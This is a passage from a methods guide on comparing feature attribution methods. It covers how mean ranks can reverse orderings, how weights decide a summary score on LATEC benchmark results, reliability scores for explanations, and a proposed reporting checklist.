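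One method should count as better than another on a property only if the difference between them is significant in the corrected paired test described earlier. When two methods nearly tie, both should stay on the list.

### How mean ranks can reverse an order

Mean ranks are popular because metrics have different units. Klein and colleagues point out that some metrics have no upper limit and that a few extreme scores can dominate an average. Ranks avoid these problems, but a method's rank depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

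Suppose method A beats method B on the first two of three metrics and loses on the third. Then someone adds methods C and D, which both score below A and B on the first two metrics and between them on the third.

| Comparison | Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods | A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Two methods | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Four methods | A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
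| Four methods | B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A leads in a comparison of two methods and B leads in a comparison of four, although their scores are the same in both. B is still worse than A on two of the three metrics. A researcher who favored B could therefore put it in the lead by adding weak methods to the comparison.

Counting the metrics on which A beats B avoids this reversal, since C and D don't affect the count. But the results of these counts can be circular. If three metrics rank three methods as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three metrics.

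Another option is to put the scores on a fixed scale. For each metric, random attributions could score 0 and a standard method, named in advance, could score 1. Adding methods C and D would then not change the scores of A and B. If each metric were instead scaled from the worst method to the best, a new worst method would shift the scale.

Mean ranks also hide disagreement among the metrics for a single property. On LATEC's images, Integrated Gradients and a method that applies LRP to attention weights have the same mean fidelity rank, 7.5. The attention method ranks first on three of the 11 fidelity metrics and 16th or 17th on three others, while Integrated Gradients never ranks below 13th. Klein and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of each method's ranks next to the mean.

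### The case for a single summary score

Combining separate results into a weighted score helps when one method has to be chosen. A software library needs one default method, and a company that retrains its model every night may want a program to choose without supervision. Setting the weights also requires people to state their priorities, which they might otherwise apply without noticing.

The trouble is that the winner depends on the weights. These three ways of averaging LATEC's image results all look reasonable:

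| Average of ranks | DeepSHAP | Expected Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity and robustness, equal weight | 6.2 | **5.0** | 8.4 |
| All 20 metrics, equal weight | **6.0** | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Three properties, equal weight | 6.5 | 9.0 | **6.3** |

A different one of the 17 methods ranks first in each row, although DeepLIFT's lead over Integrated Gradients in the last row is tiny. Expected Gradients, which Klein and colleagues recommend as a first choice, comes tenth when the three properties have equal weight. Weighting all 20 metrics equally gives fidelity 55% of the weight, because 11 of the metrics in LATEC measure fidelity.

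Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a family of reliability scores that users can combine into one number. The scores cover small input changes, duplicated features, retraining, shifts in the data and changes over time. Each has the form

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change in the attribution. A score of 1 means no change at all. They also tested how useful each method's attributions were, by training a linear model on its top-ranked features and measuring the share of variance it predicted.

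| Method | Reliability over time | Variance predicted from top features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 87% |
| Average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 23% |
| Same constant for every input | 1.00 | 0% |

The least reliable method was by far the most useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and suggest combining it with a minimum level of usefulness. Reliability scores of this form can also depend on the scale of the attributions. If the distance is Euclidean, dividing every attribution by 100 would raise the reliability score from 0.21 to 0.96 without changing the relative importance of the features.

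They also used the scores to choose among versions of a model saved during training. On simulated electricity data, this picked the version with the lowest prediction error. The test shows that using the scores did no harm when training was stable, but not that it improved the choice.

A single score is easier to defend if a good result on one property can't make up for failure on another. The researcher could first set a minimum for each property, such as beating random attributions on fidelity and passing the randomisation test. Only methods that meet every minimum would get a weighted score. The report should state the weights, explain why they suit the claim, and show the range of weights over which the top method stays the same. With fidelity and robustness alone, Expected Gradients has a better mean rank than DeepSHAP on LATEC's images unless fidelity gets more than 76% of the weight.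 Readers who care about both properties can use that result without agreeing on exact weights.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist in 2026 for studies that use attributions. It has three parts:

- **The question:** the model and the output under study, what counts as a feature and how the heatmap displays it, and the reference input.
- **The method:** how it removes features, its path or sampling scheme, the mathematical guarantees it satisfies, and its number of samples and random seeds.
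- **The evidence:** the result of a randomisation test, at least one fidelity metric and one robustness metric, and the known weaknesses that apply.

The randomisation test can use random weights or a model trained on shuffled labels. The checklist is a proposal by its two authors, who say it isn't a standard the field has agreed on.

It covers a single attribution method better than a comparison of several. One of its example reports, on an image classifier, gives a max-sensitivity of 0.18 and an insertion score of 0.74. Readers can't tell whether these values are good without scores for random attributions or for another method on the same images. Besides the statistics listed earlier for each pair of methods, a comparison should report the settings of each metric, any metrics dropped after the pilot, and the results for each property before any weighting.

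The checklist also lets researchers choose any fidelity metric from a list that includes infidelity, comprehensiveness, retraining and insertion. This allows the kind of manipulation described earlier, unless they publish their choice before the main comparison.
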